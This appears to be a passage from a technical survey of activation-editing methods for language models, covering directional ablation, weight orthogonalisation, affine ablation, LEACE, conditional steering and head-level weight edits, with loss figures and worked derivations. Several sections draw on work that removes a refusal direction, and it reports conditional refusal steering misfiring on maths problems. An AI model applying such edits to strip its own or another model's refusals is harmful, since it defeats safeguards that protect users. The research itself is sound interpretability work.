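Of the 37 variants, only full removal of a single direction increased the share of fully successful answers, by 1.6 points. The test has 2,750 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the best of 37 attempts will look good partly by chance. The result is weak evidence of an improvement, but fairly good evidence that removing one language direction did no serious harm.

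Capability may have dropped so little partly because the removal left most of the information about language in place. Punglia and colleagues trained new linear probes on the activations after projecting out up to 100 directions, one layer at a time, and the probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. The theorem about equal class means doesn't rule this out, because the team estimated the directions on one set of maths problems and trained the probes on another. A benchmark score that barely changes after a removal can therefore mean either that the model doesn't need the concept for the task or that it still has the concept.

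## Effects on the coherence of outputs

A model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write poor text, so Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss for their 13 chat models. They compared the unedited models with versions that had orthogonalised weights and with versions under activation addition, which here means subtracting the difference between the two class means from the residual stream at one layer.

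### Loss on three kinds of text

The web text came from The Pile, a large corpus, and the models read it without a chat template. The instruction data came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers. For this test, Arditi and colleagues used each model's chat template and scored only the answers. They also had each unedited model answer 100 Alpaca instructions and scored all three versions on those answers. Averaging the individual losses over the 13 models gives these changes:

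| Text | Orthogonalised weights | Activation addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile | +0.004 | +0.160 |
| Alpaca | +0.010 | +0.093 |
| The model's own answers | +0.023 | +0.313 |

Orthogonalising the weights hardly affected the loss on web text, which rose in seven models and fell in six. On the models' own answers the loss rose in all 13, but activation addition raised it about 13 times as much. The losses on their own answers for two of the models were:

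| Model | Unedited | Orthogonalised weights | Activation addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.195 | 0.213 | 0.441 |
| Yi 34B | 0.191 | 0.259 | 0.680 |

Unedited Llama-3 8B gave the tokens of its own answers a geometric mean probability of 82%. Orthogonalising the weights lowered this to 81%, and activation addition lowered it to 64%. For Yi 34B the three figures are 83%, 77% and 51%. Yi 34B had the largest rise in cross-entropy loss of any model after orthogonalisation, and it was one of the two models that Arditi and colleagues single out for drops in benchmark scores too large to be noise.

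Loss on the unedited model's own answers measures how far the edited model has moved from the original, and a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean worse text. The unedited model wrote those answers by choosing its most probable token at every step, so almost any change to the model will make them less probable. The loss is therefore higher even for an edited model that would write equally good answers in different words.

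The other two texts have different weaknesses. Some chat models handle text badly when it has no chat template. Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.975 on The Pile before any edit, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400. A change of 0.012 in a loss that high is hard to interpret.

Loss on Alpaca partly reflects how closely a model's style matches the dataset's. Activation addition lowered this loss by 0.052 in Llama-3 70B but raised the loss on the model's own answers from 0.116 to 0.265. Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on answers from another model. Its Alpaca loss fell from 1.912 to 1.626, but its loss rose slightly on The Pile and by 0.078 on its own answers. They suspect that the training answers resembled Alpaca's.

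### Why subtraction disturbs ordinary text

Activation addition shifts all text by the same amount, including ordinary text, most of which lacks the behaviour that r stands for. In a plot of activations from Gemma 7B, Arditi and colleagues show that subtracting r moved prompts with the behaviour to where the harmless prompts had been. It also moved the harmless prompts far outside the range of both groups, so later layers received inputs unlike any in training.

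Directional ablation moves each activation by the size of its component along r, so its effect on ordinary text depends on how far that text's activations are from zero in that direction. In the brevity example, the long prompts average 2.8 along r and the other class averages 7.8. Ablation therefore moves the long prompts by 2.8 on average, while subtraction moves them by 5, the distance between the means. If the means were 6 and 11, subtraction would still move the long prompts by 5, but ablation would move them by 6 on average.

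At a given layer, ablation generally disturbs ordinary prompts less than subtraction does if the prompts' average component along r is smaller than the distance between the class means. The definition of r does not guarantee this. Arditi and colleagues also discarded candidate directions whose removal changed the predictions on harmless prompts too much, which would tend to exclude directions along which ordinary text has a large component.

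### What an average loss leaves out

When a researcher measures loss on a fixed text, the model receives the correct preceding words at every position, even if it predicted them badly. During generation, the model's own choices become part of its input, so an early error can affect everything after it.

Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and an edit lowers the probability of one of them from 0.9 to 0.001. The average loss rises by only 0.014, less than the 0.018 increase that orthogonalisation caused in Llama-3 8B. In free generation, the model would almost certainly write something else at that point, and the rest of the answer could go wrong. Arditi and colleagues capped generated answers at 512 tokens, so the loss on a model's own answers doesn't measure problems that appear only later in a long output.

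Measuring the loss of the edited model's new outputs doesn't solve this, because repetition is easy to predict. If a model keeps repeating one word and gives it a probability of 0.99 each time, its loss is 0.01, far below the 0.195 of Llama-3 8B's normal answers. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that looping text had surprisingly low perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) and recommends against relying on perplexity alone to detect it.

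Repetition is easy to test for directly. Dang and Ngo count an output as degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrinks it to less than a fifth of its length. This catches loops but not fluent nonsense, which a reader or another model has to judge. Judges also need to be used with care, because when Dang and Ngo gave the same degenerate outputs to two widely used safety classifiers, one labelled almost all of them harmful and the other almost none. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that every coherence measure they used is flawed, and say they used several for that reason.

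### When zero is an unusual value

Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero, which makes sense if zero means that the behaviour is absent. Marshall and colleagues found that it made Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produce a string of digits and word fragments. This model is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a running state forward instead of using attention. When Marshall and colleagues used a reference value other than zero, the model wrote ordinary sentences. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

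The paper illustrates the contrast with one prompt, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often. RWKV's architecture also differs from a transformer's, but the explanation applies to both. If ordinary activations have a large average component along r, setting that component to zero shifts all of them, including those with no trace of the behaviour.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a few entries of the residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest and vary little from input to input. Zeroing one entry is the same as directional ablation with r along that entry's axis. Setting these entries to zero where they first appeared made perplexity infinite in LLaMA-2 7B and raised it to between 4,759 and 5,729 in LLaMA-2 13B, depending on the text. The paper also tests setting the entries to their average values, and it concludes that they act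 as biases, constants that the rest of the model relies on.

These values occur only at certain tokens. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), such a token keeps a very similar hidden state across layers, even when the input changes. That hidden state can have a large component along a difference-in-means direction r even if r represents nothing about the token. For example, if the hidden state has a length of 1,000, a cosine of 1/64 with r gives a component of about 16.

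A single average for all tokens may be a poor replacement. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) uses separate averages for massive activations at the start of the text and elsewhere.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures how unusual a replacement value is on a scale where +1 is the value a prompt normally produces, −1 is the value from a matching prompt of the opposite class, and 0 is halfway between. For an average brief prompt in our example, +1 corresponds to a component of 7.8 and −1 to 2.8. Zeroing the component therefore puts it at about −2.1, well beyond the opposite class's value of −1.

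Ahmad and colleagues applied this scale to single neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Between +1 and −1, the effects of other parts of the model changed almost in proportion to the value, but beyond −1 they levelled off. Measurements within the normal range may therefore predict the effect of zeroing poorly.

The amount removed also affects how much the choice of replacement matters. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares replacing a component's output with zero, with its average, and with its value on another input. The three methods agreed to within seven percentage points when they replaced only the components that a prediction depended on. When they replaced everything except those components, 33% of predictions survived with zeros but only 3% with values from other inputs. The zeros had also removed the components that were working against the prediction,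 so a researcher who tried only zeros would have overestimated how well the remaining components work alone.

### Affine ablation and its weight version

Affine ablation sets the component along r to a reference value taken from real activations. Let m be the mean activation of the prompts without the behaviour and d the distance between the two class means. In this notation, the formula from Marshall and colleagues is

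x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m) + s·d·r

The first two terms are directional ablation. The third adds back the average component of prompts without the behaviour. The last is an optional activation addition scaled by s. At s = 0, every activation gets the average component of the prompts without the behaviour, which is 2.8 in the brevity example. At s = 1, every activation gets the average component of the prompts with the behaviour, which is 7.8 in that example.

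The three interventions change the components of the two long prompts as follows:

| Intervention | Long, first | Long, second | Average shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Subtracting 5r | −3.6 | −0.8 | −5 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Affine ablation with s = 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

Affine ablation erases as much information as directional ablation, because each method sets the component along r to a single value for every activation. But affine ablation uses an average value, which occurs regularly in the model's activations. The whole vector may still be atypical, because the model may never combine that value along r with the vector's values in other directions.

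The weight version must produce the same stream after every write. Suppose the reference value after write k is c_k, which may change with depth. While the model runs, affine ablation computes

x_k = P(x_{k−1} + W_k t_k) + c_k r

The previous step left the stream with a component of c_{k−1}, so Px_{k−1} = x_{k−1} − c_{k−1}r. Substituting this gives

x_k = x_{k−1} + PW_k t_k + (c_k − c_{k−1})r

A model with orthogonalised weights computes the first two terms on the right. The third is a constant, so it can be added to the output bias of write k. For reference values of 2.8, 3.5 and 5, we would add 2.8r to every orthogonalised token embedding, then 0.7r and 1.5r to the output biases of the next two writes.

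If the reference value is the same throughout, the differences are zero and only the embeddings need the constant, as in the earlier example. The derivation assumes full coverage, but Marshall and colleagues intervene at only one layer. Editing the writers up to that layer would also change what the earlier blocks compute.

A shared embedding matrix causes more trouble here than it does for ordinary ablation. Adding the same multiple of r to every row raises every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But orthogonalising the rows also removes each token's component along r, which would otherwise be multiplied by the final stream's component of 2.8. A token with a component of 2.2 would therefore score 2.2 × 2.8 ≈ 6.2 lower than under affine ablation at run time, before normalisation scales both scores down. As before, a separate, unedited unembedding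 matrix avoids the discrepancy.

### How normalisation enlarges the rest

In the earlier example with (1, 2, 3), normalisation made the untouched entry about 24% larger after the projection. The size of this effect depends only on the cosine between the activation and r. Suppose an activation has length L and a cosine of κ with r. Its component along r is κL, so after ablation its length is

√(L² − κ²L²) = L√(1 − κ²)

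RMSNorm divides by a number proportional to the length. The remaining directions therefore come out larger than they would have without the ablation, by a factor of 1/√(1 − κ²):

| Cosine between activation and r | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |

The enlargement is tiny for most directions, because unrelated directions typically have cosines near 0.1 or lower. It matters when r overlaps a component that every activation shares. Affine ablation reduces the enlargement if the reference value is close to the original component, because the activation's length then hardly changes.

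When applied after the last layer, the factor multiplies every token's score, as Dang and Ngo prove. With a factor of 1.15, a gap of 2 between the scores of two tokens becomes 2.31, and if these are the only candidates, the probability of the higher-scoring one rises from 88% to 91%. This rescaling alone can't change which token is most probable, but it makes sampled text less varied, as lowering the sampling temperature would. At earlier layers, the enlarged values pass through nonlinear blocks, so the effect on the scores is no longer a simple multiplication.

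Experiments that remove whole components confirm this enlargement. In the small model Pythia-160M, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed one attention head and looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head had the greatest direct effect. LayerNorm enlarged the rest of the residual stream for all of these tokens when the head's output was set to zero, and for 98.75% of them when it was set to its average.

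However, the enlargement seems to explain little of how later parts of a model compensate for such a removal. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they audited to it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) kept the normalisation statistics of GPT-2 small at their original values during the removal, and the backup components stood out even more clearly.

### Repetition after removing a direction

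Dang and Ngo show how projection can cause repetition. They project r out only after the last layer, where nothing but the final normalisation and the unembedding follows. There, the scores for the next token become

(original scores − √n · κ · f) / √(1 − κ²)

where n is the number of dimensions in the stream and f is the list of token scores that r alone would produce. The projection therefore subtracts a multiple of the same list at every step. If κ is large on all text, the subtracted part can outweigh the model's own preferences. The same few tokens then win every time, whatever the preceding words.

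This happened in Gemma 2 9B, where half of the outputs on a set of 240 requests were degenerate after the projection. Dang and Ngo compare the spread of the subtracted scores with the spread of the original ones. The ratio averaged 1.03 for this model and direction, and was at most 0.90 for every other combination of model, direction and sample they tried. In those other combinations, at most 4.2% of outputs were degenerate. This fits the explanation well, but only one model crossed the threshold, so the threshold's exact position is uncertain.

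One way to reduce degenerate outputs is to remove from the direction r its component along the average activation of ordinary prompts, then rescale the result to length one. In Gemma 2 9B, projecting out this corrected direction instead of r lowered the share of degenerate outputs from 50% to 1%.

Affine ablation also prevented the collapse, but it lowered the quality of some answers. In Gemma 2 9B, a judge model rated 28% of the edited model's answers to ordinary instructions worse than the unedited model's, and 4.5% better. The activations for ordinary prompts vary along the shared average direction. Affine ablation removes part of that variation when r overlaps with this direction, while ablating the corrected direction preserves it. The comparison covers only the last layer, so it doesn't show which method is better in the middle layers, where Marshall and colleagues worked.

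Ablation can change much of a model's wording without making its answers less coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, the uncorrected projection substantially changed the wording of 88% of the answers to ordinary instructions. But the judge's preference between edited and unedited answers stayed within 10 percentage points in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and method. The exception was affine ablation in Gemma 2 9B.

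Raising the strength to remove a stubborn behaviour can damage unrelated text more than it reduces the behaviour. Dang and Ngo tried directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Full removal changed the judged emotion by only 2.9 points on average. At strength 3, which turns the component into minus twice its original value, the corrected directions removed 60% of the emotional words and rewrote 53% to 62% of unrelated answers, but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points. The tone of a text depends on many words, so an angry scene can still read as angry without the vocabulary of anger.

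Counts of degenerate outputs also need a baseline. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) removes groups of directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split activations into many features. The experiment compared features related to storytelling with equally large random groups:

| Model | No removal | Random features | Storytelling features |
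| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama | 8.1% | 7.0% | 14.1% |

The rate rose from its baseline by 10.6 percentage points in Gemma and by 6.0 in Llama, although the final rates were similar. The results with random features show that almost half of the rise in Gemma could come from removing any features at all. The effect on storytelling remained after the paper excluded every prompt with a degenerate output, so repetition did not cause it.

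The software that runs the model can also cause repetition. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran Llama-3.1-8B on a program that can intercept activations, 13% of its conversations fell into loops, both with and without directional ablation. Under 1% did when they ran the same weights on their usual program.

### The smallest edit that equalises the class means

Affine ablation still discards an activation's entire component along r, including variation unrelated to the concept. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) keeps as much of that variation as it can. It makes the class means equal, which gives the same guarantee against linear probes as projecting out the difference in means. *LEACE* proves that the method makes the smallest average squared change to the activations of any affine edit with this guarantee.

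The method first subtracts the overall mean μ and transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. It then projects out the differences between the class means and reverses the whitening. With two classes, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as He and colleagues note, and the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − r(q·(x − μ))

Here r is the difference-in-means direction, and q is Σ⁻¹r divided by r·Σ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Directional ablation and LEACE both subtract along r, but directional ablation uses r to measure how much to subtract, while LEACE uses q.

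In effect, LEACE replaces the component along r with the best linear prediction of it from the rest of the vector. The rest has the same mean in both classes, so the prediction does too. For example, take r = (1, 0) and two classes with two activations each. The second entry has the same average in both classes, but within each class the first entry is larger when the second is. The overall mean is (3, 0), and q works out as (1, −1):

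| Class | Original | Directional ablation | Affine ablation at 3 | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| A | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (3, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 11 | 2 | 1 |

All three edits make the classes identical. Most of the change under directional ablation comes from moving the average from 3 to 0, which affine ablation avoids. LEACE halves the remaining change, because it keeps the part of the first entry that the second predicts.

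Directional ablation is still the smallest change that sets an activation's component along r to zero, but equal class means don't require a component of zero. In the example, LEACE leaves components of 4 and 2. LEACE is an oblique projection, which means that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but the change it makes isn't perpendicular to the space where the results lie.

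A smaller average change doesn't always give better control of behaviour. In preliminary tests on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE didn't make their results more consistent and often made them worse. Whitening also requires an estimate of the full covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

### Erasing parts of speech at every layer

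*LEACE* tested concept scrubbing on part of speech, using 18 tags such as noun and verb. Concept scrubbing fits a separate eraser for each block's input, working in order from the first block. According to the paper, iterative nullspace projection deletes so many dimensions that applying it at several layers reduces the output to gibberish.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte. These values aren't comparable with those of Arditi and colleagues, who report loss per token in natural logarithms. SAL (spectral attribute removal) also equalises the class means, but it uses an orthogonal projection and no constant term, which makes it the closest equivalent of directional ablation for several directions. The random control deletes as many dimensions as there are independent differences between the tags.

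| Model | Unedited | Random | LEACE | SAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

The method used to remove a concept can matter as much as the choice of concept. When part-of-speech information was removed from LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 and LEACE by 1.04, although both give the same guarantee against linear probes. About 60% of the increase from SAL was therefore unnecessary for that guarantee. An experimenter using only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

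The paper concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded information about part of speech. Deleting the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect, which supports this conclusion. But this control doesn't account for how much each deletion changes the activations. Seventeen random dimensions out of 4,096 would typically hold about 0.4% of an activation's squared length, and the part-of-speech directions may hold far more.

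The Pythia results suggest that some of the rise in loss is general damage. Predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 on the same text, and three of the four Pythia models had a higher loss than this after LEACE. A model that had lost only its knowledge of grammar could still have used these frequencies. The LLaMA models stayed well below their corresponding value of 2.90, so the conclusion that the loss rose because grammatical information was removed is more convincing for them.

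Concept scrubbing also has a weight version, but it edits different matrices from weight orthogonalisation. The erasers act on the copy of the stream that each block reads, just after normalisation. If a block multiplies this copy by a matrix A, and the eraser is Mx + c, then

A(Mx + c) = (AM)x + Ac

The edit can be folded into the query, key, value and MLP input matrices, with a bias for each. Every layer can have its own eraser without the conflicts that arise when the matrices writing to the residual stream remove a different direction in each layer. The residual stream still contains the concept, so the unembedding can read what the token embedding wrote there unless another eraser is applied to the unembedding's input.

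## Edits that depend on the input and edits to single components

When both methods completely remove one direction from everything a model writes to its residual stream, they give the same outputs, apart from the exceptions already described, so the choice between them is practical. Directional ablation runs alongside the model, so it can apply to only some requests and at a different strength each time. Weight orthogonalisation produces a model that runs on standard software, and the edit can target a single attention head or neuron.

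### Reversal and storage

Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as how far someone can undo or adjust a change to a model without lasting side effects. They rate steering as reversible and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Directional ablation is also reversible, since an operator can switch it off between requests.

Switching the projection off halfway through an answer does not fully reverse its effect. Attention computes vectors called keys and values from each token's stream, and the software stores them for later tokens to use. The vectors stored before the switch still come from the projected stream. Replacing them requires processing the whole text again, and the words already written stay the same.

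Weight orthogonalisation is also reversible for anyone who keeps r and the row rᵀW for each edited matrix. In Llama-3 8B, these rows contain 4,096 numbers for each of the 32 attention output matrices, 14,336 for each MLP output matrix, and one for each of the 128,256 tokens in the embedding table. The total is about 718,000 numbers, or 1.4 megabytes in a 16-bit format, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. Keeping the original file is simpler and avoids rounding errors.

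Storage matters more when a server handles requests with and without the edit at the same time. With edited weights, it needs two copies of the model. With directional ablation, it needs one copy and a number g for each request, set to 1 or 0:

x′ = x − g·r(r·x)

### Testing the activation before intervening

An operator could set g by hand. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute it from the activation instead. Their method, CAST, adds a vector to the stream and does not project anything out. It uses a behaviour vector v, which changes what the model does, and a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt:

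x′ = x + g(x)·α·v

Here α is the size of the push. The method projects x onto c and calculates the cosine between x and that projection. g(x) is 1 if the cosine is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The cosine works out as |c·x| divided by the lengths of c and x, so it is never negative. With c = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6. The formula therefore measures how closely an activation lies to the line through c, but not which side it is on. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through the function tanh, which alters the scores somewhat.)

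To find c, they average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, using prompts of the chosen type and others. After subtracting the overall mean, they take the direction along which these averages vary most. They then search over layers and thresholds for the combination that best balances missed prompts against false alarms. The search also tests whether the intervention should apply above or below the threshold, since the chosen type may score lower than the rest. Reversing the comparison makes the intervention apply to exactly the prompts it used to skip. Several conditions can be joined with "or", even if each works best at a different layer.

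Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse chosen types of prompt. Adding the refusal vector unconditionally raised refusals on all prompts. When CAST tested each prompt before adding the vector, the refusal rate for ordinary instructions rose by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points in the three models for which the paper lists figures.

They note that most runtime steering methods could use such a test, and directional ablation could too. To remove brevity only from answers to maths questions, one would choose c to represent maths prompts and have the code subtract g(x)·r(r·x).

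However, timing is harder for ablation than for addition. Directional ablation covers every layer, but a test at layer 7 finishes only after the first six layers have processed the prompt. The keys and values stored for those layers come from an unprojected stream, and later tokens attend to them. Full coverage would require running the prompt through those layers again with the projection on. CAST can avoid this by testing in an early layer and adding its vector only in later ones.

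The test takes little compute. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) runs it only while the model processes the prompt, as the original code does. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out the disadvantage that CAST steers the entire answer once the test triggers.

### When the test picks the wrong prompts

Conditional steering depends on how well the test sorts prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, one of the models, the search produced a cosine threshold of 0.048 at layer 7. Two unrelated directions in that model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so small differences in cosine determine whether steering is applied.

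*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST scored 0% on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, in every model it tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. The search had fitted the threshold to separate two sets of prompts, so the threshold could misclassify a third kind.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* found the opposite error in Gemma 2 2B. The test seldom triggered, so the intervention did little to reduce toxic text, though it did not harm capability. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST worsened MMLU scores and perplexity. It worked better in the 7B version, and the paper suggests that larger models give the test more information. Both papers propose methods that compete with CAST. A threshold fitted on prompts that included maths might have avoided the worst result.

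Other methods adjust the edit to each activation. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one that rotates an activation only if it already points towards the target direction, and another, SADI, that amplifies selected entries in proportion to their size. Directional ablation also depends on the activation, but without a test, because it removes nothing from an activation with no component along r. A test is useful when r·x is large on prompts where the behaviour should stay.

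To measure what the test contributes, researchers need to hold everything else fixed. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage, does this by comparing conditional and unconditional steering with the same vector and strength. The equivalent for directional ablation would compare the same projection with and without the test.

### Removing short reasoning from a few attention heads

Weight edits can also be selective by changing only some parts of the model. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) studied three reasoning models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The models sometimes reasoned very briefly and then got easy problems wrong.

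Sun and colleagues collected answers to 1,000 GSM8K training problems and compared answers with more than 1,000 reasoning tokens to answers with fewer than 100. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the reasoning tokens. As a check, they added small multiples of these vectors throughout the model. Pushing towards short reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models. Pushing towards long reasoning on GSM8K raised accuracy by about 10% in the 8B model but lowered it about as much in the 1.5B model.

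An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head has its own slice of the output matrix. Sun and colleagues averaged each head's output over the short answers and measured its component along the short-reasoning direction. If the four heads in a layer had average components of 0.1, 2, −0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 2, all due to the second head because the other three cancel out. They then edited the 2% of heads with the highest components, most of which were in the middle layers.

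This score uses only the short answers. A head that writes 2 along the direction in every answer therefore scores as high as one that writes 2 only in short answers, even though the first head can't account for the difference between short and long answers.

For each chosen head, ThinkEdit replaces its slice W with PW, where the projector P uses that layer's own direction. (In the paper, activations are rows, so the projector goes on the right of the matrix.) The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so 2% is about 20. Each slice has 4,096 × 128 entries, so the edit changes roughly 10.5 million of the 8 billion parameters, or 0.13%, which agrees with the reported 0.1%.

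ThinkEdit weakens the tendency towards short reasoning but does not remove the direction from the model, because the unedited components can still write along it to the residual stream. If a chosen head pushes towards short reasoning on one problem and towards long reasoning on another, the edit deletes both contributions, because r and −r give the same projector.

The table shows the change in overall accuracy in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

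| Model | GSM8K | MMLU elementary maths | MATH, easiest level | MATH, hardest level | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14B | +2.7 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +6.7 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| 1.5B | +4.2 | +17.7 | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The average gain is 2.43 points, but almost half of the total gain comes from the 1.5B model on elementary maths, where the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and gave a direct answer. Without that result, the average is 1.3 points. The GSM8K gains are more convincing because they occur in all three models and are well above the variation between runs.

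Accuracy rose by an average of 5.44 points among the shortest 5% of answers. These answers also became longer, from 73 to 93 tokens in the 8B model on GSM8K. The shortest 5% can cover different problems before and after the edit, so part of the gain may come from which problems received short answers. In 9 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the unedited model's shortest answers were already more accurate than its answers overall. The 14B model, for example, scored 96.3% on its shortest GSM8K answers and 90.8% overall.

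Average length over all answers rose by about 3.5% in the two larger models and fell by 6.7% in the smallest, so the edit did not simply make the models write more. The original version of the paper has no control that edits randomly chosen heads, so it can't show how much the choice of heads mattered. It also has no benchmark outside maths, so it can't show what the edit did to other abilities.

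The project page for the later conference version, *ThinkEdit* (2025), reports larger gains of 6.39% on short-reasoning cases and 3.34% overall from editing about 4% of the heads. It still gives the share of changed parameters as 0.1%, although editing 4% of the heads in the 8B model would change closer to 0.3%.

### Sharing out the strength

ThinkEdit removes the direction completely from the chosen heads and leaves the others alone. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, give each component its own strength, which can also be negative, so that the edit amplifies some components and suppresses others. A component W is either one head's slice of the attention output matrix or the column through which one MLP neuron writes to the stream. The direction r is the normalised difference between a block's mean outputs with and without the desired behaviour. The edit adds a rank-one matrix:

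ΔW = λ·u·kᵀ

For an input t, this edit changes the component's output by λ(k·t)u. The vector u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs produce it, and λ scales it.

Sun and colleagues require the edit to change the output only along r. For any vector z perpendicular to r, λ(k·t)(z·u) must therefore be zero for every input t. Since k·t is nonzero for some inputs, z·u must be zero. The only vectors perpendicular to every such z are multiples of r, so u must lie along r. This follows from their design choice and would hold whatever the model had learned.

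They choose k so that the edit acts most on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along r. What it writes there is r·(Wt) = (Wᵀr)·t. If k points along Wᵀr, the change is exactly proportional to this amount. Scaling k to length one gives

ΔW = (λ / |Wᵀr|)·r(rᵀW)

Weight orthogonalisation subtracts the matrix r(rᵀW) from W. Steer2Edit adds the same matrix scaled by λ/|Wᵀr|, which multiplies whatever a component writes along r by 1 + λ/|Wᵀr|. Setting λ = −|Wᵀr| gives orthogonalisation. The new part of Steer2Edit is its rule for choosing a different λ for each component.

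That rule starts from a score g, the cosine between r and the component's output for its average input. The method maximises the sum of g·λ over all components, minus a penalty on the sizes of the λ values. The penalty has two parts. One grows with the absolute value of λ and sets small edits to zero, and the other grows with its square and restrains large ones. The solution is

λ = sign(g)·max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

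where ρ controls the total amount of editing and α the balance between the two penalties. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, four invented heads would receive these edits:

| Head | g | λ | Length of Wᵀr | Multiplier along r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

Heads C and D have the same score, but the edit only weakens C, while it reverses D and makes it stronger. This happens because λ doesn't account for how strongly a component can write along r. The score also depends on the average input, so the method would not edit a head that pushes towards the behaviour on half of its inputs and away from it on the other half.

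At matched performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% in safety (measured by refusal rates), 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in reducing reasoning length, averaged over two models for each behaviour. All three baselines add vectors: RepEngineering to the output of every block, CAA at a single layer, and ODESteer adaptively at that same layer. None of them projects a direction out, so the results don't show that weight edits work better than directional ablation.

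The experiment compares selective scaling with addition, so it doesn't show that editing weights is better than intervening at runtime. Each edit affects the output of a single component, and code that rescaled the same outputs while the model runs would produce the same text. The advantage of editing weights here is compatibility with standard software, and Sun and colleagues accept that extra engineering could reduce that advantage.

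The edits also indicate where each behaviour is located. The best settings changed a small number of attention heads for truthfulness and MLP neurons across many layers for reasoning length. The two baselines that intervene at one layer hardly shortened the reasoning. ThinkEdit had attributed short reasoning to a few heads, but it scored only heads, so it could not have found a contribution from neurons. Steer2Edit also used different models from ThinkEdit and had the opposite aim of shortening reasoning.

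### Whether a weight edit must ignore the input

An edited matrix is the same for every input, but the change it makes to the output depends on the input. If a head's output has a component of 3 along r for one prompt and 1 for another, orthogonalising the head's slice removes 3 and 1 respectively. Sun, Yan and Weng make this point about ThinkEdit, which they contrast with adding a fixed vector.

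Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) encountered the same property in *First-Order Steering*, which does the reverse and turns weight updates into steering vectors. The shift that a weight update causes in the activations depends on the input, so they had to average it over a dataset to get a fixed vector. For the head above, the average would be 2, and subtracting it would leave components of 1 and −1 instead of zero. Kunda and colleagues prove an upper limit on the averaging error. This limit grows with the spread of the activations and with how quickly the shift changes from one input to another.

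Zhu and Khalili design the dependence on the input deliberately. Their method, WAQS, trains a probe that scores how strongly an activation x expresses a concept:

f(x) = xᵀAx + b·x + c

where A is a symmetric matrix, b a vector and c a number. It then moves x in the direction in which the score rises fastest:

x′ = x + α(2Ax + b)

Suppose x is a single number, the score is −(x − 3)² and α is 0.25. The update is then x′ = x − 0.5(x − 3), which moves 1 to 2, leaves 3 unchanged and moves 7 to 5. The update is affine, so it folds exactly into a linear layer.

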